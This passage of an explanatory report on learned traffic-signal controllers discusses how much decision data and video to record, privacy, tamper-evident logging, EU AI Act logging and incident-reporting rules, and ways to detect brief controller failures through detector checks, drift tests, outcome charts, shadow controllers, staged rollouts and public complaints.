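Suppose the policy receives 200 numbers once a second and the recorder stores each in four bytes. In a day, that comes to:

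200 × 4 × 86,400 = 69,120,000 bytes ≈ 69 MB

A video stream of 2 megabits a second needs 250,000 bytes a second:

250,000 × 86,400 = 21,600,000,000 bytes = 21.6 GB

So one camera's video takes up more than 300 times as much space as the inputs. Even if the raw readings, scores and other fields triple the size of the decision record, a year of records takes up about 76 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory card. A year of video from four cameras takes up about 31.5 TB. In a city with 578 signals, as many as Bangkok has, the tripled decision records would take up about 120 GB a day, and video from four cameras at each junction would take up about 50 TB a day.

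Careless design can waste some of this advantage. For example, a recorder that saved the Manchester policy's whole input at every decision would store each snapshot twenty times. The random state can also be large. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, has a state of about 2,500 bytes, so saving it every second would take up 216 MB a day, three times as much as the inputs. The recorder only needs to save the state once at the start and then count how many numbers the software draws.

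### A rolling buffer for video

Decision records are small enough for a city to keep all of them, and it can save video only when something happens. A rolling buffer continually overwrites the oldest video with the newest, and 450 MB holds the last 30 minutes of one stream. When a trigger occurs, such as a conflict monitor trip or a rejected request, the software copies the five minutes before and after it to permanent storage. Each event takes 150 MB per camera, so three events a day take 450 MB, compared with 21.6 GB for saving the whole day's video.

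The weakness of this buffer is that a failure nobody notices doesn't trigger a save. If the policy skips a queue of cars while every light stays lawful, the buffer overwrites the only pictures of the queue half an hour later. A driver who complains the next morning is too late to save them. Jill Gallegos's call to Denver's 311 line would probably have been too late as well if the only video at the junction had been in a buffer like this one.

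A longer buffer would help with complaints. Three days of video from four cameras takes up about 259 GB, which is affordable at a troublesome junction, though perhaps not at every junction in a city. A longer buffer doesn't help with failures that no one reports, which is a good reason to keep decision records whether or not anything triggers a recording. Engineers who learn of a fault months later can then search the old records for it.

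The buffer also has to survive the failure, so it shouldn't sit in memory that a power cut erases.

### What Gurugram keeps

An operator may record far less than this. In Gurugram, a city near Delhi, the development authority is fitting 111 junctions with signals that adjust to traffic. Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode* reported in September 2026 that the authority keeps no separate records of maintenance calls or minor breakdowns, so it has no data on how often the equipment fails or how long repairs take on average. The newspaper calls the system adaptive but gives no indication that it uses a learned policy.

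Officials said that disruptions were rare and that there were no recorded cases of prolonged breakdowns. One official said that teams repair cameras within four hours, that heavy dust can blur the cameras' view, and that periodic breakdowns can stop them detecting traffic. These claims may be true, but without the records nobody can check the repair time or find out whether the short breakdowns cluster at one junction. The newspaper's reporters found one signal that was often not working.

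Police officers regularly switch the signals to manual control in heavy traffic, and a senior traffic officer said they follow no specific protocol. An officer may have a good reason, such as a flooded road, but if nobody writes it down, a later investigator can't tell a deliberate hold from a bad decision by the software. The Indiana codes include an entry for manual control, but it shows only that someone switched it on or off.

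A much simpler record would help. The US Federal Highway Administration, in its archived signal timing manual, advises cities to log the actions they take after a complaint and to keep a database of equipment failures, timing changes, public comments and crashes. None of this requires new equipment. If Gurugram recorded the date, the junction and one line of text for each breakdown, it could at least see which cameras fail most often.

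### Objections to keeping so much

The most serious objection is privacy. Counts of vehicles rarely identify anyone, but video can show faces and number plates. The European Union regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act. A city can reduce the problem by analysing the video in the cabinet and keeping only counts, but it then loses the best evidence that a count was wrong. Keeping counts for a long time and video for a few days seems a reasonable compromise. Tracks of individual road users need more care than counts, since a cyclist who crosses at five every morning may be easy to identify.

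Cost is a weaker objection to keeping decision records than to keeping video. Sending the 200 inputs to a central server takes 6.4 kilobits a second, while each camera needs 2 megabits a second. Most of the expense probably comes from getting equipment from several vendors to supply the fields and share a clock, and from paying someone to look at the results. Both are much easier to arrange in the original contract than after a failure.

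Vendors may also object that the records reveal trade secrets. A hash discloses almost nothing about a policy's weights, but a competitor with enough inputs and scores could train an imitation. To reduce this risk, an independent body could hold the encrypted records and open them only for an investigation.

Someone could also alter the records, and a vendor or city facing a claim for damages has a motive to do so. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) recommends a chain of digital signatures. The logging software signs each entry with a key that the AI system doesn't hold and links it to the previous entry, so a change to any entry breaks the chain. An unsigned log can still have value as evidence, because an investigator can often compare it with the conflict monitor's log or with video. The article, written by someone developing a tool for signing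 logs this way, goes too far in claiming that logs have no such value if someone could have altered them unnoticed.

Whoever controls the signing key can rewrite the whole chain, and someone who deletes the latest entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks complete. The city can guard against both by sending the newest link to an outside organisation every hour. But a signature does not show whether what the recorder wrote, such as a vehicle count, was correct.

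The rarer the failures, the longer the records need to be kept. In the earlier example, a fault in one cycle out of 10,000 causes about 17 failures in six months, which may be enough to find a pattern but is too few for a method that needs 50. Decision records are small enough to keep for as long as the policy is in service, and for some time afterwards in case its successor starts from the same weights.

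### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to keep automatic logs throughout their life. According to Help Net Security, these logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires the provider to explain how to collect and interpret the logs, and Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months.

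The Act doesn't prescribe a format or, for systems like traffic signals, any particular fields. A provider could perhaps comply by logging errors, restarts and version changes but no scores or inputs. That log would do little to help explain an action that was legal but wrong. A regulator might object that the log fails to identify risks, but the Act's wording allows either interpretation.

It is also uncertain whether a learned signal controller is high-risk. The category includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which have a separate section on road traffic, the European Commission explains that a failure of such components could endanger lives and disrupt society. Its examples from other infrastructure include an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

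Unlike a fire alarm, which exists to protect people, a signal policy is usually meant to reduce delay. Under the amended Act, AI used only to optimise performance or improve service efficiency, with no safety-related role, isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A vendor could argue that its policy falls outside the category because the signal controller and the conflict monitor prevent dangerous combinations of lights. This is a fair point about conflicting greens, but it is less convincing for a queue that backs up onto a railway crossing, or for pedestrians who wait so long that they cross on red. Camera software that extends the crossing time for slow walkers looks much more like a safety component, since people could be hurt if it failed to detect them.

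The question has no immediate consequences, because the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) still gives that date. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, which would leave providers three months to use it before the rules apply.

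Some controllers may remain outside the rules for longer. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules cover systems already in service when they start to apply only if the systems' design changes significantly, and it is unclear how the dates apply to public authorities. Many traffic signals belong to public authorities. It may also be hard to say whether retraining a policy on new traffic data counts as changing its design.

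### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the Act, which the July amendment didn't change, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Providers would not have to report most transient failures. A failure that ends without repair is hardly an irreversible disruption, so the provider would have to report it only if it led to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breached certain fundamental rights. If a traffic signal showed green in every direction for five seconds and caused no crash, the provider would probably not have to report it, even if cars nearly collided. The authorities may not hear of a recurring fault until someone is injured.

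When a report is due, Article 73 bars the provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has informed the authorities first. This should discourage a vendor from retraining the policy at once and discarding the old version, but inputs that nobody recorded are still lost.

### The logging standard

A technical standard could fill in the details that the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, was open to a vote until 10 February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development, along with a standard on what data an AI incident report should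 contain.

It is unclear whether ISO/IEC 24970 has since been published. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, refers to a 2026 edition but offers only the December 2025 draft for sale. A catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC draft lists June 2027 as the forecast date for its European publication.

A second document, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this international work with Article 12. If the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In June, national standards bodies were still commenting on it. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first standard to get that status, in autumn 2026, was about quality management.

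According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the ISO/IEC draft calls for logs during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It mostly lists information about errors: codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, with times and component identifiers. These records would help explain a crash or a lost connection. But a skipped queue produces no error code, and the draft doesn't impose a fixed set of fields, so a provider could follow it and still leave out the policy's scores. A city that wants the scores would have to ask for them in its contract.

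## Noticing a brief failure while it happens

Even a complete record of a failure is of little use if nobody knows when to look. Reports on signal performance often give averages, which can hide a brief failure almost completely. Suppose a policy skips a phase once, and 12 vehicles each wait an extra 90 seconds, adding 1,080 seconds of delay in total. If 600 vehicles use the junction during the 15-minute reporting period, their mean delay rises by only 1,080/600 = 1.8 seconds.

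The 95th percentile may hardly change either, because the 12 vehicles make up only 2 percent of the traffic. The longest wait shows the failure much more clearly. If it is normally 70 seconds, it could rise to 160.

Averages can mislead in the same way on a power grid, where a protection relay disconnects ("trips") a line when it detects a fault. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (2026) describes an event in which a learned policy should not have tripped. The policy waited at most of the steps but tripped once. A step-by-step score would be high even though that one trip made the outcome wrong, so the study also scores each event by its first trip.

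A monitor for brief failures therefore has to look at individual events. It can check the detectors, test whether the traffic resembles the training traffic, measure outcomes such as waiting times, or compare the policy's choices with another controller's.

### Checking the detectors

The simplest monitor checks whether each detector's readings are physically plausible. *Impact of Communication/Detection Degradation on Advanced Traffic Management Systems Operations* (Lin, Fabregas and colleagues, 2009) reports that many networked controllers can already recognise a detector that is stuck on, stuck off or chattering. In its survey, Florida agencies with such systems reported that 10 to 20 percent of intersections had at least one detector fault at any time. Those figures are old, but they suggest that such a monitor would have many real faults to find.

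Since a zero can also mean an empty road, the monitor has to wait before it reports a detector as stuck off. If cars arrive on a side road at random, one every two minutes on average, a working detector will register nothing in about one out of every 150 ten-minute periods. A time limit long enough to avoid those false alarms will miss a one-second dropout.

The opposite check, which treats five minutes of constant presence as a fault, can also go wrong. An 18-metre detector in a busy left-turn lane may always have a vehicle over it, so the check will classify a working detector as broken. If the controller then replaces the detector's readings with a fixed ten-second green, the check itself causes the delay.

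Some faults are subtler than a stuck detector. A project for the Oregon Department of Transportation compares the relationship between traffic volume and density at a detector with the expected curve, both at the start and over time. According to Northern Arizona University, this monitoring should find performance problems short of complete failure. But drawing a curve takes many readings, so the method is better suited to detecting slow deterioration than a brief dropout.

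The rate of change is more useful for catching a dropout. In the earlier invented example, the dropout cut the north-south count from 14 to 7 in one second. Seven vehicles can't leave a lane in a second, so a monitor that reads the detectors every second could reject the count. With readings ten seconds apart, about five vehicles could have left, so the fall would look much less suspicious. Checking the detectors won't catch a policy that chooses badly from correct readings.

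### Testing for unfamiliar traffic

A monitor can also compare current traffic with the traffic used for training. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, do this with the share of vehicles in each phase. Their distance is the largest difference in any one share:

D = maxᵢ |p(i) − q(i)|

Here p(i) is phase i's share of the vehicles in training and q(i) is its share now. Suppose four phases carried 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the vehicles in training and now carry 37, 27, 24 and 12 percent. The largest change is 4 percentage points, so D is 0.04.

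The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares running totals instead. The combined share of the first two phases has fallen from 70 to 64 percent, so this distance would be 0.06. Running totals depend on how engineers happened to number the phases, so the simpler formula is a sensible choice. However, a threshold set for one distance doesn't apply to the other.

Tonguz and Taschin trained a policy on one morning hour of traffic from a junction in Orem, Utah, and tested it in simulation on other hours of the same day. Travel time here includes any wait to enter the simulated road.

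| Hour | Distance from training | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 74 seconds |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 221 seconds |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 315 seconds |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 635 seconds |

The last two hours are almost equally far from the training traffic, but travel time was twice as long in one as in the other. The total number of vehicles also differed, and the distance doesn't include it. In further simulations that varied the distance and the number of vehicles separately, a rise of 0.02 in the distance increased travel time by 42 percent on average, and 500 extra vehicles an hour increased it by 76 percent. The experiments didn't include a conventional controller, so it is unclear how much of the delay a different controller could have avoided.

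Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could withdraw the policy when the distance reaches 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. On the day they tested, this rule would have left the policy running from 9 to 10 am, when travel time had tripled.

The one-hour window is also too long to detect brief failures. Suppose a phase carries 20 percent of the 3,978 vehicles in the training hour and its detector records nothing for a minute. The detector misses about 13 vehicles, which raises the distance to only 0.003. The detector would have to record nothing for about 14 minutes to raise the distance to 0.04.

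A shorter window doesn't solve this, because the monitor would then raise alarms constantly in normal traffic. One minute of the same traffic contains about 66 vehicles, and if they arrive independently, chance alone makes a 20 percent share vary with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

Other tests score each reading separately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, recommends watching for both single unfamiliar inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. Neither test will detect a bad choice made in familiar traffic, such as one caused by a near tie between two options.

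### Measuring outcomes

An outcome monitor works from what happened to the traffic, for example how long the longest-waiting vehicle waited. The simplest version raises an alarm when any wait passes a limit. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, instead adds up smaller excesses over time:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − ν − k)

Here xₜ is the longest wait in cycle t, ν is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total g can't fall below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when g passes a chosen limit.

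Suppose the longest wait is normally 50 seconds, the allowance is 10 and the alarm limit is 100. If waits settle at 75 seconds, each cycle adds 15 to the total, so the alarm comes in the seventh cycle. If a skipped phase causes a single wait of 140 seconds, the total rises by 80, then falls back to zero over the next eight normal cycles without triggering an alarm. A plain limit of 120 seconds would catch the skipped phase at once but miss the 75-second waits, so it makes sense to run both checks.

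A limit on waiting times has to apply to each wait. In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) train a traffic signal policy under a 120-second limit on the expected value of the longest wait. Nine periods with a longest wait of 100 seconds and one with a longest wait of 300 seconds would average exactly 120 seconds and satisfy that limit.

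Outcome monitors respond late because they have nothing to measure until someone has waited. They also can't measure waits in a queue that the detectors miss.

### Running a second controller without letting it act

Another monitor runs a second controller on the policy's inputs, without letting it change the signals, and compares its choices with the policy's. The result depends on which second controller the city picks.

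An exact copy of the policy running on another computer should nearly always agree with the original. A disagreement suggests a hardware error, a different software version or a near tie that rounding resolved differently. Comparing the two could catch a brief processor error as it happens. It can't reveal a weakness in the policy, because the copy has the same weakness.

Comparing a learned controller with a conventional one can reveal a brief failure as it happens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* points out that researchers often compare learned policies mainly with fixed-time control, although actuated control is the usual practice. Actuated control is also better for monitoring, because it can show when ordinary rules would have served a waiting queue.

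A learned policy is supposed to behave differently from an actuated controller. If the two disagree on a fifth of decisions, a thousand signals would produce 1.7 million disagreements a day. A more useful alarm might require that the actuated controller has called for a green on one road for a full minute while the policy has not given it one. The actuated controller must receive the phase that is actually running, or it will start responding to the results of changes that never happened. Neither comparison catches a false reading that both controllers receive.

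### How many false alarms a city can handle

A thousand signals that each decide every ten seconds make 8.64 million decisions a day. Even a monitor with only one false alarm per 100,000 decisions would raise about 86 false alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take an engineer more than 14 hours. If the city also had two real failures a day and the monitor caught both, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

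Even setting such a threshold takes a lot of data. To judge a new score, Chandra and colleagues rank it among n scores from normal operation:

p = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high) / (1 + n)

With n normal scores, the smallest possible value is 1/(1 + n). To reach one in 100,000, the monitor needs 99,999 normal scores, or nearly 12 days of decisions from one junction. If unnoticed failures occurred during those days, their high scores would make similar failures look more normal later.

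Requiring two tests to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, but it also misses more failures. Suppose each test raises one false alarm per 1,000 decisions and catches 90 percent of failures. If the tests err independently, both will raise a false alarm on the same decision once in a million decisions, or about nine times a day across the city, and both will catch only 81 percent of failures.

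The errors may not be independent either. Heavy rain can blur a camera and slow the traffic at the same time. If 5 percent of one test's false alarms coincide with the other's, the city gets 432 joint false alarms a day instead of nine.

This rule is most likely to miss brief failures because they often produce only one sign. A one-second dropout may fail the detector check without pushing any wait past its limit, and a skipped queue may cause a long wait even though every reading looks familiar.

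A reasonable compromise is for the system to save evidence when any single sign appears, but to alert a person only when there is a combination of signs or one very serious sign. Saving ten minutes of video from one camera's rolling buffer for each of the 86 false alarms would take only about 13 GB a day for the whole city.

### Detection rates that researchers have measured

Most published tests on traffic concern unusual traffic, not faults in a learned controller. Chandra and colleagues report that 4.1 percent of the locations their method flagged were false alarms (the false discovery rate). This rate differs from the number of false alarms per decision, and it doesn't show how many events the method missed. The method works in 15-minute steps, so it may dilute a skipped phase as a 15-minute report does.

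*BigSUMO* (2026), a system for analysing traffic data, looks for interruptions in loop-detector data logged by traffic signals and in the paths of individual vehicles. Its developers say the loop-detector method is currently much more reliable, which is encouraging for cities because they often already have these logs.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a learned controller for electricity distribution with a built-in alarm. Several versions of its neural network estimate the result of each action. If they disagree too much, a conventional optimisation program takes over. The operator sets the share of unfamiliar situations the system may miss, but a strict limit could cause frequent handovers in normal conditions. Zhang tested the controller in simulation.

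The most detailed measurements come from simulated robots and a simulated moon lander. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), researchers introduced nine kinds of fault while a learned policy landed the spacecraft and eight monitors checked for them. The table shows five of these faults, each with the monitor that best separated faulty from normal steps. The false-alarm figures use a threshold at which the monitor caught 95 percent of faulty steps, and the delay figures use one fixed in advance on normal runs.

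| Fault | Normal steps that raise an alarm | Average steps before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Readings randomly set to zero | 0% | 1 |
| Controls sometimes stuck | 51% | 45 |
| Abnormally strong movements | 17% | 297 |
| Gradual change in movement | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 85% | 323 |

Each run ended 334 steps after the fault began, and a missed fault counted as 334, so the monitors usually responded very late or not at all to the last three. The excellent result for missing readings probably won't carry over to traffic, because zero is a strange height for a lander in flight but a normal vehicle count. Delayed readings are easier to catch at a junction than this table suggests, because the controller can check each reading's timestamp.

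On average, CUSUM (cumulative sum) did no better than chance at separating faulty from normal steps. Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit sustained changes and be weaker on brief ones, but it was not the best method for gradual changes either. A chart of waiting times might do better, since the result depends on which quantity the monitor adds up.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same researchers, compares 15 monitors in six simulated environments. The best one learns how the state normally changes after each action and flags changes that don't fit. When it caught 95 percent of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8 percent of normal ones. At that rate, a thousand signals would produce 1.1 million false alarms a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more faults.

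The monitor averages its scores over 20 steps. This made it more accurate because the faults lasted until the end of each run, but the average could hide a brief fault. If scores are normally about 1 and a single step scores 10, the average rises to only 1.45. With decisions every ten seconds, 20 steps also take more than three minutes. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) improved on strong existing monitors by about 5 percentage points with just two statistics, but one of them is a mean over the whole run, which could also hide a brief fault.

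In these tests, eight of the 15 monitors appeared to detect a fault in runs that had none, because their scores naturally changed as a run went on. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each faulty step with the same step of a normal run. A city should likewise compare a monitor's score at 5 pm with its scores at 5 pm on other days, since a comparison with 3 pm may only detect the rush hour.

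### Releasing a new policy in stages

Tests before release can miss a fault, as Anthropic's standard evaluations did in 2025. A city can therefore install a new policy at a few junctions first and compare them with similar junctions that keep the old one. If the new policy fails once per 100,000 decisions, installing it at a thousand signals would cause about 86 failures on the first day, compared with about one at ten signals.

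The drawback is that rare failures take longer to appear. Ten signals make 86,400 decisions a day, so it takes about three and a half days, or 300,000 decisions, to have a 95 percent chance of at least one such failure.

It takes much longer to show that the new policy is worse than the old one if both sometimes fail. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the number of decisions needed in each group is:

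n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the old policy fails once per 100,000 decisions and the new one fails twice, each group needs about 2.35 million decisions for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting one when none exists. With ten signals in each group, collecting that many decisions takes 27 days. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the test takes about nine months.

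If the monitor adds one false alarm per 100,000 decisions to each group and nobody separates them from the real failures, the trial takes 45 days instead of 27. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If most of them happen at one junction, the trial provides less evidence than the number of decisions across the ten signals suggests.

The trial also needs to cover varied traffic conditions. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) reports that policies trained on traffic with incidents transferred poorly to ordinary traffic. An update meant to handle blocked lanes could therefore make traffic worse on normal evenings, and a trial during a month with few incidents would not test whether the update handles blocked lanes any better.

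### Using reports from the public

People at a junction can notice a failure that every monitor misses, because they don't depend on the junction's detectors. But Lin and colleagues warn that public feedback is informal and often unreliable. People readily report signals that have gone dark, but they may not recognise a detector fault or a drifting clock, or know which junction caused a delay. Stand-alone signals had no way to report faults to a central office, and most agencies did routine maintenance at most twice a year.

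For each report, the city should record the junction, the direction of travel, what the person saw, when they think it happened and when they called, so that staff can search the event log for a matching event. Suppose a driver calls at 5:50 pm to say that the side road got no green about 20 minutes earlier. Staff could search from 5:10 to 5:50 for the longest gap between that road's greens, then read the decision records from that gap. At one decision every ten seconds, those 40 minutes contain 240 decisions.

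The search should reach further back than the caller's estimate because reports often come late. *FT-AED* (2024), a benchmark for detecting freeway incidents, describes a crash in Tennessee that a monitor flagged 17 minutes before the official report. This is a single selected example, and the monitor's threshold allowed a 10 percent false-positive rate, but it shows how long after an event a report can come.

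A match can also be a coincidence. If waits of more than two minutes occur at random twice a day at this junction, an unrelated 40-minute window has about a 5 percent chance of containing one. If they occur 20 times a day, the chance is 43 percent, and a match is weak evidence of a connection. In Denver, a wide enough window would match the all-green display reported on 25 July with the voltage entry of 27 July, but that would not show that they were related.

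An alarm without a matching report may still indicate a real incident. *Know Unreported Roadway Incidents in Real-time* (2024) found that some unmatched road-incident alarms coincided with real disruptions in the traffic data, so the researchers stopped counting those alarms as false. This is reasonable, but the false-alarm rate then depends on how they define a disruption. A city could keep unmatched alarms and unmatched reports in separate lists and recheck both when new evidence arrives.

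Staff can also use confirmed reports to test the monitors. If they confirm 20 reported failures and the monitors had flagged 12 of them, the monitors caught 60 percent of the failures that people noticed and reported. Engineers can use the other eight to work out which check to add, and can try it on the saved inputs before they install it.
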